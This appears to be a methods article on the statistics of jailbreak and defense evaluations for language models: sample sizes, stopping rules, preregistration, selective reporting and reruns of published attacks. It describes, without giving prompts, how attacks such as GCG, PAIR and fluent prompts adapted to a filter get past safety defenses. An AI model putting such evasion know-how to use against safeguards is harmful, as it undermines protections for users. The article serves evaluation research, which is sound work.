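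Failure rates also need a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for that share is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience.

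For very rare failures, a better search can provide more evidence than additional ordinary requests. Suppose that a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The team's two success rates are invented, and in practice the 90% figure would have to come from tests on a model known to be unsafe. The calculation also treats a hundred attempts by the same team as one trial if each attempt builds on the last.

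### The cost objection

Beyer and colleagues note an objection to their own recommendations: larger studies may require too much compute for the researchers who develop new attacks and defenses. Strong attacks search through discrete text, which is harder than adjusting the pixels of an image, and testing with weak attacks would make a defense look better than it is. With its standard settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the target model for each request, plus 500 backward passes to calculate gradients. PAIR needs less compute but can still require about 60,000 forward passes across the target model and the model that writes the attack prompts.

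At 256,000 passes per request, comparing two defenses takes about 800 million passes with 1,570 requests each, compared with 51 million with 100 requests each. Testing five training runs of each defense on the larger set would take 4 billion. Few university groups could run that many passes for every idea, and requiring them to would favor large companies. Smaller sets of requests let researchers test more ideas and discard bad ones sooner. Beyer and colleagues add that machine learning has progressed despite noisy and flawed measurements, for instance in image generation.

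Large effects can be detected with small studies. If an attack succeeds on all 50 of 50 requests, the exact 95% interval for its success rate starts at 92.9%, which is enough to show that the model is vulnerable but not that the attack is better than one that succeeds 95% of the time. *GuidedBench* uses similar reasoning to justify its 200 requests, reporting more than 90% power on the grounds that gaps between jailbreak methods usually exceed 10 points. However, its intervals averaged 6.2 points wide, while 200 independent outcomes near a 50% success rate would give a width of 14. At such rates, an unpaired comparison with 200 requests per method has only 52% power to detect a 10-point gap. A small change to an existing method may also gain much less than 10 points.

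A carefully chosen subset can be smaller than a random one and predict the full score as accurately. Beyer and colleagues cite work by Polo and colleagues in which 100 selected questions closely predicted scores on all of MMLU. Such a subset may be less reliable for a new attack that succeeds on different requests from earlier attacks. Even a perfect prediction of the score on a full set of 400 requests would still include the noise from having chosen those 400.

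Beyer and colleagues propose that each benchmark come with a small, fixed development split. Researchers would use it to try out ideas and run the full set only for their main claims. A shared split would also reduce the need to rerun all the older methods for a fair comparison, as later teams must do when every team picks its own subset. The main risk is that reviewers start to accept results from the development split as sufficient. Trying out ideas on the split takes fewer requests, but the final comparison still needs as many requests and runs as the formulas require.

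### Stopping early

Sequential testing can reduce the number of requests needed for that final comparison, because researchers test requests in batches and stop when the result is clear. Ordinary tests do not account for repeated checks. If a researcher checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the false positive rate is about 14%. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals can fail in the same way. Requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five checks planned in advance keeps the overall rate at 5%.

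Other methods allow any number of checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which work like a gambler's balance. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the hypothesis of no difference. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore stop the study as soon as the balance reaches 20.

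For two attacks on the same requests, a simple version uses only the requests on which the outcomes differ. The balance grows by 40% when attack A alone succeeds and shrinks by 40% when attack B alone succeeds. A split of 12 to 2 in A's favor gives a balance of 1.4¹² × 0.6², or 20.4, which is enough to stop testing. A split of 20 to 10 gives only 5.1, so testing would continue. The researcher must choose the bet size before seeing the outcome, and a poor choice delays the result.

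*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules, including one that stops when the estimate is precise enough. It argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever the reason for stopping, if the statistical model and prior are appropriate. The requests must also come in random order, and the target model must not change during the test. But this validity does not guarantee a 5% false positive rate. With a flat prior, stopping as soon as a gain has a posterior probability of 97.5% produces about as many false positives as repeated ordinary significance tests.

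Stopping at the first convincing result tends to overstate the gain, because testing ends when the estimate happens to be high. Setting a minimum number of requests reduces this effect. Sequential testing over requests does not reduce the noise between training runs, so a claim about a training recipe still needs several trained models.

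## Selective reporting and preregistered comparisons

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that researchers choose one comparison in advance and report it whatever the result. In practice, they may run several versions and decide afterwards which to present. Even if each test is correct on its own, the published result can be misleading because the researchers chose it for looking good.

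### How selection produces gains

Suppose a team trains its new defense with five seeds and reports the best run, but trains an older defense only once. If the two defenses are equally good and results follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the new defense will appear 4.7 points better on average. It will beat the single run of the older defense five times out of six, since each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best.

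| Seeds tried for the new method | Average apparent gain if runs vary by 4 points | Chance of beating one run of an equally good method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 points | 67% |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 75% |
| 5 | 4.7 points | 83% |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 91% |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 95% |

An attacker may reasonably keep the best of several searches, but a fair comparison then gives the older attack as many searches.

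Choosing a favorable subset of requests can have a larger effect, because subsets are small. If 400 requests are split into ten categories of 40, and a new attack and an equally strong old one each succeed on about half of them, independently of each other, the gap in each category has a standard error of 11 points. In the category with the largest gap in its favor, the new attack will lead by about 17 points on average. If the judge is also chosen afterwards, three judges and four subsets give 12 versions of the same comparison. The chance that at least one shows a false gain at the 5% level is between 5% and 46%, depending on how strongly their results are correlated.

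Selection can also enter through the baseline. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, point out that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. Part of the resulting gain is luck and disappears when the researchers repeat the comparison with new seeds and requests. The rest is real, because tuning usually improves a method, but it comes from comparing tuned settings with untuned ones. It will remain in repeated comparisons unless the researchers tune the baseline equally.

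A paper that tests a method on many combinations of models and attacks can also emphasize the ones where the method wins. Four attacks on five models make 20 tests. If the method has no effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests that share requests are not independent, which can lower this chance, but the expected number of false positives is still one.

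*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* ranked 91 jailbreak templates by their success rate on each of 150 small models. The best template for one model was also the best for a second model in 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed of their safety training, and in 27% of pairs that also differed in their pretraining run. Each template's rate came from only 5 to 24 prompts, which helps explain why the best template often differed even between closely related models. A paper that names the strongest of many attacks on one model therefore gives weak evidence about which attack is strongest on another.

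### Correcting for several tests

Two standard methods adjust for the number of tests. Suppose that a researcher compares a new defense with an old one under five attacks and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest:

| Attack | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.010 |
| B | 0.022 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 0.05 × 2/5 = 0.020 |
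| C | 0.028 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 0.05 × 3/5 = 0.030 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.050 | 0.05 × 5/5 = 0.050 |

Without correction, four results are significant. Holm's method starts at the top and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Attack A passes and B does not, so only A is significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead finds the lowest row whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts that row and every row above it as significant. That row is C, so A, B and C are all significant, even though B's p-value is slightly above its threshold.

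Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, so it suits a claim that a defense works against each attack listed. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way. It suits a first screening of many attacks, where a few false positives do little harm.

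The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can decide whether a difference is significant. In Chandrahas's MMLU reanalysis, the three gaps between neighboring models in the ranking that were not significant were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Each has a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03 by an ordinary z-test. They were not significant because the Holm correction covered all 36 pairwise comparisons, including those between models far apart in the ranking. All three would be significant without correction or under Benjamini-Hochberg.

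Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. With 20 tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0025. To have an 80% chance of detecting a particular difference at that threshold, a study needs about 1.9 times as many requests as it would for a single test at 0.05. Naming a single main test in advance avoids this loss of power.

Neither method works if the researcher leaves out the tests that found no significant difference. A reader who sees three significant results cannot correct for 17 other tests that the paper does not mention.

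### What a preregistration fixes

A preregistration is a dated record of what researchers will compare and how, made before they see the results. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Researchers enter their hypotheses, design and analysis plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. They can keep the record private until they publish, and they may depart from the plan if they report and explain each change.

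*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that the term "preregistration" is ambiguous, because some people assume that reviewers assess the plan and others do not. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the study starts and promises to publish the result if the researchers follow the plan, so a negative result has the same chance of publication as a positive one.

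For a comparison of two attacks, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Difference between the best-of-50 rates of attacks A and B on one released model |
| Requests | All 400 text requests in HarmBench |
| Model settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature, reasoning on or off |
| Budget | 50 attempts per request, with equal compute for both attacks |
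| Tuning | 20 configurations of each attack, tried on separate requests |
| Judge | One named version, plus human labels for 100 random responses per attack |
| Seeds | Three searches per attack and request, all reported |
| Stopping rule | No analysis until all searches finish |
| Main test | 95% interval for the average difference across requests |
| Smallest gain that matters | 8 points |

The last entry has to match the size of the study. By the earlier formula for paired comparisons, a study with 400 requests can detect an 8-point gap even with one search per request, if the attacks' outcomes differ on 30% of requests. For a comparison of defenses, the record would also give the number of models to train with each recipe. It should specify how failed runs will be handled, since dropping them afterward favors the less stable method.

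### From language processing to jailbreak studies

Preregistration comes from clinical trials and spread to psychology and economics before it reached machine learning. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, and found four papers that mentioned preregistration. Only two of these shared a preregistration of their own.

Hofman and colleagues adapted preregistration to prediction tasks by splitting it into two stages. Before training any model, researchers write down the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. After tuning but before using the test set, they add the final model, its seeds and any changes to the plan. The two stages suit machine learning because researchers can't specify a model in detail before building it.

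Six doctoral students tried the protocol on the task of predicting depression among teenagers from survey answers. Five saw clear value in it, but several needed reminders to commit to a single choice. When interviewers asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described steps that would use the test data again. A form alone evidently does not prevent selection if researchers do not understand its purpose.

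By 2026, several safety studies had preregistered their tests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* fixed each prediction, and the rule for interpreting it, before the relevant experiment. One prediction was that the choice of pretraining data would affect which jailbreaks work on a model at least as much as the pretraining seed, but the seed had the larger effect. For two models from the same pretraining run, the rates at which they failed to refuse each prompt had a correlation of 0.984. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and also changing the data lowered it only slightly more, to 0.779.

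The researchers also wrongly predicted that models from one pretraining run would remain similar, with a correlation above 0.811, even after safety training on different data. The correlation was 0.558, so the paper limits its main claim to models with the same safety training. If the researchers had not fixed the threshold in advance, they could easily have described 0.558 as moderate similarity that supported the theory.

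The same study shows that a registered analysis can be wrong. The researchers planned to check how often two templates with similar average success swap ranks between models. The rate was 58.5% for models from different pretraining runs and 18.6% for models from the same run. But the planned grouping used averages that included the two models under comparison, which inflates the first figure. When the researchers grouped templates by their gap in success on one model, the rates were 43.4% for different runs and 29.3% for the same run. The paper reports both analyses and lists other departures from the plan. For example, the plan required a repeated training run to match the original within 1% on a measure of text prediction, but the researchers accepted a difference of 4.7%.

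*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical information that language models leave out, includes a table comparing its registered plan with what the researchers did. The plan called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. The researchers also planned to check the evaluation's agreement with physicians and revise its instructions if agreement was too low, but they never ran the check. Readers can see these serious departures only because a plan exists.

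A time stamp on a registration does not prove that the study came later. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that a dishonest researcher can register a study after running it, or register several plans and show only one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this by committing to tests on models that do not yet exist. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and registered the full protocol in March 2026. They then ran the main test on the first eligible model released afterwards and exploratory follow-ups on five later ones. Researchers could register a comparison of two jailbreaks for a model's next release in the same way, although the new model might refuse so reliably that neither attack succeeds.

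### Testing a model against itself

Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to choose which results to report, but it does not show whether the measurement itself produces false differences. A null test checks this by comparing two things known to be the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies how fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. Every version of two small models answered every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance alone. The interval excluded zero for 1 of 40 versions on questions about oversight and for none of the 40 on harmful requests.

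Such a test repeats the same model on the same questions, so it does not measure training-run noise or prompt noise. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which adds error to comparisons that used more than one server.

Kaplan fixed the main comparison and analysis before each experiment, but not the margins for equivalence. A margin of 5 points served as a working threshold during planning, but the paper states that it was not fixed before the measurements. An author who chose the margin after seeing the result could count almost any small difference as equivalence. The paper therefore reports how large a change each result leaves possible. For example, it rules out a difference in self-interest of more than about 3 points between a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was 75% harmful and one fine-tuned only on correct advice.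 Readers can compare this bound with their own margin.

The result also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. It held with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the one trained on correct advice. This is why the example record above includes the model settings.

An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), set its margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before comparing ways to make models cheaper to run. One condition was a faster method of generating text that, in theory, leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, so any difference would point to a software fault. This check exposed two faults during development. The study also included two methods known to reduce output quality, to confirm that it could detect real losses.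 It detected both, although the losses were about twice as large as Kaplan had predicted.

Researchers can run a similar check before collecting any data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistic both with no effect and with an artificial effect of known size. This showed whether the test would produce too many false positives and whether it could find a real effect.

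For defenses, the natural null test is to repeat the attack with no defense in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which examines whether seven defenses fail on the same requests. Excluding the strongest defense, the correlations between pairs of defenses ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of defenses exceeded this average by more than 0.03, while the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.09. The correlations therefore do not show that any two defenses share a weakness beyond some requests being easier for the attack than others.

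On a second model, Llama 2, the result depended on the number of seeds. After two seeds, the correlation without a defense was 0.50 and no pair of defenses exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the first result. A third seed lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. The three estimates ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so the comparison was too noisy to support either conclusion. A team free to stop after two seeds could have reported that the second model confirmed the first result.

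### Attacks that adapt to the defense

The main objection to preregistration in this field is that nobody can specify a good attack beforehand. A competent attacker studies the defense and changes the attack until it works. As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, researchers have repeatedly broken defenses that seemed robust against a fixed set of attacks. In their own data, a filter that looks for unlikely text blocked all 100 prompts ending in a standard nonsensical suffix, but none of the 100 fluent prompts that a search had adapted to the filter. Researchers who fixed the prompts in advance could have reported perfect protection.

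The usual reply is to preregister the comparison but not the attack. Researchers specify the requests, the judge, the computing budget, what the attacker knows about the defense, and how the results will count. The attacker may try anything within those limits. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment had roughly this form, with a new search against each defense under a stated budget. Stating the budget also clarifies what a failed search means. When all 300 attempts against the seven combined defenses on Llama 2 failed, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported that the search had found no successful attack within its budget, rather than a success rate of zero.

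This reply is correct but incomplete, because the result also depends on the choice of attack method. On the first model, a classifier that screens prompts and responses let through 3% of attacks by a search that tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request. It let through 19% of attacks by another model that rewrote its own prompts, although that method tried only 24. A registered comparison using only the search would have been precise but far too optimistic about the classifier. The record can require at least two kinds of attack and score each defense against the most successful one.

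A limit on compute also doesn't account for human effort. A team that spends a month breaking a rival's defense and a day attacking its own will find the rival's defense weaker, even if it uses the same number of queries on each. Limiting the time spent on each defense or having outsiders attack both would reduce this problem. The two-part record also helps. The team adapts its attack on development requests for as long as the plan allows, registers the final version, and then runs it on requests it has not used.

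Some claims can be tested without preregistration. If a developer claims that a defense cannot be broken, one confirmed and repeatable success refutes the claim, however many earlier attempts failed. Preregistration is important for rates and rankings, because they depend on the failures as well as the successes.

### Exploration, cost and shared test sets

Much useful research starts without a hypothesis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. Preregistration allows such work as long as the researchers label it exploratory and test the finding again on new data. In Kaplan's drift study, for example, a preliminary run covered seven tendencies, and self-interest showed one of the largest changes, a fall of about 18 points. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments,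 where the fall was 12 points. The early estimate was uncertain, with an interval from 7 to 30 points, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up an effect because it looked large.

Preregistration paperwork takes little time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report little overhead in their own projects, partly because ethics reviews and model documentation already require similar descriptions. A registered report takes longer, and because developers replace models within months, the target model may be out of date before reviewers approve the plan. The larger burden is running every planned seed and baseline, though an unregistered study needs the same runs to support the same claim.

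Hidden test sets offer some of the same protection. In the shared tasks that Hofman and colleagues describe, an organizer publishes training data and keeps the test answers secret so participants cannot tune their methods to them. For jailbreaks, the organizer would have to hide the requests and run each team's attack on them. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new held-out sets regularly, such as every quarter. They found that a defense trained on prompts from one dataset looks more robust in tests on that dataset, a problem that fresh requests would help expose.

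A shared leaderboard also gives every team the same requests, judge and budget, and each team has a reason to tune its own method well. But teams can submit many versions and keep the best, so the top score is partly luck. Organizers can limit this by letting each team name one final entry and ranking those entries on requests that nobody has used.

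## How often reported gains exceed the noise

No study appears to have estimated what share of published gains in attack success rate exceeds the noise. The closest estimate is from natural language processing, where Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the improvements reported on one collection of tests came from comparisons with adequate power. For attacks and defenses, the evidence consists of audits of reporting practice, one large rerun of published attacks, and individual comparisons that can be recalculated from the published rates.

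### What papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% (about 71 papers) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. It also describes benchmark papers, about 8% of which concerned alignment, rather than papers that propose an attack or a defense.

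A result reported without an interval may still be correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites the 16% figure and warns against concluding that all the reported differences are noise. If a paper states its success rates and the number of requests, readers can calculate an approximate interval, but they cannot estimate how much results vary between training runs or attack searches if the researchers did only one run.

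*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) audits work closer to jailbreak research. Fifteen researchers checked 72 peer-reviewed papers from security and software engineering conferences for nine common pitfalls. About half of the papers studied the security or safety of language models themselves. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. The nine pitfalls include data leakage and failing to specify the exact version of a model, but not missing confidence intervals or the use of a single seed, so the audit doesn't show how many of the results are noise.

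Beyer and colleagues write in *Position* that safety evaluations rarely report uncertainty, but they give no count. Some authors defend the omission. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a defense against malicious fine-tuning, says in its submission checklist that its improvements are large, that repeating experiments on language models takes too much compute, and that omitting uncertainty is standard in the field.

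Other papers report more detail. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) evaluates a defense on 600 prompts in its main tests and on 100 from HarmBench, with three generation seeds each. It calculates 95% intervals by resampling the prompts 5,000 times. It reports the standard deviation between seeds separately and notes that this is not a confidence interval. The seeds capture variation in responses but not variation from repeating any training. *SkillSafetyBench*, the agent benchmark with three repeated runs, gives exact counts and leaves its 30 risk categories unranked. In 27 categories, the number of successful attacks varied by at most one between runs, but each category contains only about five cases.

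The checklist in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls for intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds on the main results, and for the variation across seeds, rephrased prompts and versions of the judge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on their own models, requires at least a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gives full credit only if the number of runs is also reported. But STREAM covers only chemical and biological evaluations, so a developer could follow it completely and still publish jailbreak or prompt injection rates without intervals.

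### Rerunning thirty published attacks

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to reimplement 30 published attacks and tested each one under the conditions of the original paper, as far as these were known. On average, the reruns succeeded 0.26 points more often than the papers had reported. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Ignoring the direction, the average gap was 5.9 points according to the listed rates. (The paper gives 5.7, because three of its listed differences do not match the rates beside them.)

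Sampling noise could account for much of that. If each published rate and each rerun came from a separate random set of 100 requests, chance would produce an average gap of about 3.6 points, or about 5.0 with 50 requests. Many reruns probably used some of the same requests as the original papers, which would lower these figures. The largest gaps are harder to explain by chance. One attack's rate rose from 68% to 88%, a gap of 3.5 standard errors with 100 requests. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to more reliable retries in their version.

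The procedure also partly explains the small average gap. When a rerun fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, the team gave it an extra round of repairs, but they did not reexamine reruns that came out too high. The repairs raised the rates of six attacks by roughly 9 or 10 points on average. Without them, the reruns would have averaged between 1 and 2 points below the published rates.

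Access to the original code made a larger difference. For five attacks, the success rate averaged 86.3% when the agents could consult the official code and 66.5% when they had only the paper. The published average was 77.0%. The team chose some of these five because their reruns had exceeded the published rates by the most, so the effect is probably smaller for a typical attack. Across all 30 attacks, reruns averaged 4.5 points below the published rates for the eight without usable code and 2.0 points above them for the other 22.

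These results concern the success rate of each attack and not its lead over a rival, which is what most papers claim. Four of the papers, however, contributed two variants of an attack tested on the same model, so their reruns also show whether the gap between the variants persisted:

| Variants | Published gap | Gap in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM over SATA-ELP | 20.0 points | 23.6 points |
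| JAIL-CON-CIT over JAIL-CON-CVT | 13.0 points | 12.5 points |
| WordGame over WordGame+ | 4.5 points | 2.7 points |
| RA-DRI over RA-SRI | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

All four gaps kept their direction, which would happen one time in 16 if the variants were equally strong. This is encouraging, but it is a mild test because two variants from one paper share most of their code, so a mistake in reimplementing them would tend to affect both. A gain over another team's method depends on two separate implementations.

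### o1 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Beyer and colleagues reanalyzed a comparison from OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a method for training models to reason about safety rules. The comparison bears on the claim that o1 handles both harmful and harmless requests better than existing models. The table adds intervals to Beyer and colleagues' results, which are based partly on counts estimated from a figure. The last column gives the range of p-values that a paired McNemar test could produce.

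| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Difference and 95% interval | p, unpaired | p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 8.6 points (2.8 to 14.4) | 0.004 | 0.008 or less |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 4.0 points (−1.1 to 9.1) | 0.12 | 0.002 to 0.14 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 2.0 points (−2.5 to 6.5) | 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.42 |

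Under the automated judge, o1's advantage over Claude on StrongREJECT is significant regardless of how much the two models' failures overlap. But the judge understated Claude's rate of safe responses by about 11 points and o1's by about 4.5. With human labels, roughly three quarters of the gap disappears. The remaining 2 points could be a small real advantage or none, and only the results for each request could narrow this down.

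The claim is also harder to establish because it requires two improvements at once. Even if the true differences were 8.6 and 4.0 points, independent tests of this size would both reach significance only about 28% of the time. An unpaired test needs about 820 harmless prompts per model to detect a 4-point difference with 80% power. Beyer and colleagues recommend CoCoNot, a larger set with 1,306 such prompts. Tests for needless refusals take little compute because they require one response per prompt and no search for an attack.

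None of this refutes the original paper, which also drew on OpenAI's larger internal tests. Beyer and colleagues name it as one of the few papers that report uncertainty. They object that outside researchers have only the public datasets, on which a similar improvement would be inconclusive.

### Large and small gaps recalculated

Chu and colleagues, who used 160 questions, and Nguyen and colleagues, who used 50 requests, also report enough data for such calculations. The rates below for Nguyen and colleagues are from the language-model judge. LAA and AutoDAN search for effective prompts automatically. DeepInception embeds the request in a fictional scenario, and the rewriting attack rephrases it over several rounds.

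| Comparison | Rates | Gap and 95% interval | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA and AutoDAN on Llama 3 | 88% and 52% | 36 points (27 to 45) | 7.6 |
| LAA and AutoDAN on Llama 3.1 | 55% and 50% | 5 points (−6 to 16) | 0.9 |
| Rewriting and DeepInception on Vicuna, original budgets | 64% and 32% | 32 points (13 to 51) | 3.4 |
| DeepInception and rewriting on Vicuna, revised budgets | 66% and 16% | 50 points (33 to 67) | 5.9 |
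| DeepInception and AutoDAN on Qwen3 | 50% and 46% | 4 points (−16 to 24) | 0.4 |

These comparisons include both large and small gaps by design, so they can't be used to estimate how common either kind is. The intervals use the unpaired formula. They leave out attack-search noise because each search ran once. If every attack's success rate also varied by 5 points between searches, the three large gaps would still be at least 2.7 standard errors.

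Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks using three models and three judges, which gives nine rankings, and all nine can be checked. In three of them, the leading attack is significantly ahead of the second by an unpaired test. In the other six, the lead is between 0 and 10 points and not significant. Pairing could make at most one of those six leads significant by the mid-p test, even with the most favorable overlap between the two attacks. Most of these rankings therefore do not establish which attack is best, although they often separate the strongest attacks from the weakest.

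The large gaps may not carry over to other models. LAA led AutoDAN by 36 points on Llama 3 but by only about 5 on its successor, a drop of about 4 standard errors. Testing more questions on Llama 3 would have measured the 36-point lead more precisely, but it would not have revealed the drop.

### Changes that noise cannot explain

Some defenses lose more of their apparent strength under a better attack than noise could plausibly explain. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with public weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B whose weights the defenses' developers had released. They used the same kind of search as in their test of seven defenses, with 40 trials for each of nine tampering attacks. The worst-case harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models.

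Picking the worst of 360 trials inflates the score somewhat. If the score is an average over StrongREJECT's 313 requests, its standard error is below 0.03, and the highest of 360 equally strong trials would be at most about 0.08 too high. Even after subtracting 0.08, the models would still score well above 0.6. This result covers only the worst case, so a defense that failed here may still weaken some attacks or force an attacker to search for longer.

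Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of such defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning. In tests by other teams, the best defenses held for only several hundred. The reruns of RepNoise and TAR showed that a seed can decide whether a single fine-tuning attack succeeds, so chance may have contributed to some of the original results. But a difference this large across a whole field points mainly to weak attacks in the original tests.

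The number of attempts can have an equally large effect. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one response per request, their language-model judge found no harmful responses. With 100 responses per request, it found harmful responses to 25 of the 50 requests (50%), while an informal check by hand gave 42%. The increase from 0 to 25 successes is about 7 standard errors, even though the model and the requests were the same.

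### Is noise the main problem?

Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets and other sources of noise can make it impossible to compare methods fairly. The evidence supports this for close comparisons, such as the two leading attacks in most of the rankings by Nguyen and colleagues or the two models' human-labeled results on StrongREJECT, and for general claims based on a few attacks. Fang and colleagues report that on GPT-5.1, attacks that try many random variants succeeded 50.9% of the time, compared with 26.8% for attacks that learn from the model's responses. They found the reverse on GPT-4, where the rates were 45.0% and 71.5%. The groups contain only five and six attacks, and success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%. If rates within each group have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 21 points, so neither result reliably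 shows that one type of attack works better than the other.

The concern about noise is weaker for gains of 30 points or more, which exceed the sampling noise even on 50 requests. *MetaDefense* gives this as its reason for not repeating its experiments. The reasoning is reasonable for noise from the choice of requests, but not for variation between training runs, because a team that trains a model once cannot know how much the result would vary.

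Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned with validity than with sampling variation, and the effect sizes support this priority. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of responses allowed to DeepInception and the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, the gap between the two attacks changed by 82 points, far more than sampling noise could explain even with 50 requests. Defenses can also reverse a ranking. Chu and colleagues report that a filter called PromptGuard reduced LAA's success rate to 0%. They also report that PAIR and TAP, which were far behind LAA without defenses, still succeeded on more than 15% of questions against eight defenses combined.

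But correcting these validity problems often makes noise more important. In the comparison of o1 and Claude, human labels removed a bias and left a gap of 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 313 requests. Differences between attacks may likewise shrink when their budgets are matched, as may differences between defenses when they are tested against strong attacks, and smaller differences require larger studies to detect. A researcher who fixes only the validity problems may therefore get a fair but inconclusive comparison.

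Beyer and colleagues present an argument against their own position, that rankings and progress survive imperfect measurement. They cite Salaudeen and Hardt, who found that improvements in the design of image-recognition models often carry over from one dataset to another. In jailbreak research, the four pairs of variants that Fang and colleagues reran kept their order. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that the order of attacks stayed the same when they changed the seed or required ten harmful verdicts instead of one, though on only ten prompts.

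The comparison with image recognition has limits. The usual ImageNet test has 50,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points, so even small improvements can be distinguished from sampling noise. Tests on 100 harmful requests have a standard error up to 25 times as large. Errors in jailbreak evaluations can also differ between the methods being compared. When Monteuuis and colleagues made their judge's verdicts more random and still required ten harmful verdicts in a row, measured success rates fell by 15 to 54 points, depending on the attack, model and judge. Unequal drops of that size can easily reverse the ranking of two attacks with similar success rates.

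Research on adversarial attacks against image classifiers is a closer precedent, and a less encouraging one. These attacks make small changes to an image so that a model misidentifies it. Beyer and colleagues note that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, partly because faulty evaluations hid which defenses were effective. Over the same years, image models got better at recognizing ordinary pictures. Progress there may have been easier to measure because ordinary accuracy is tested on a fixed set of images, whereas a defense is tested against an attack, and a weak attack can make an ineffective defense look effective.
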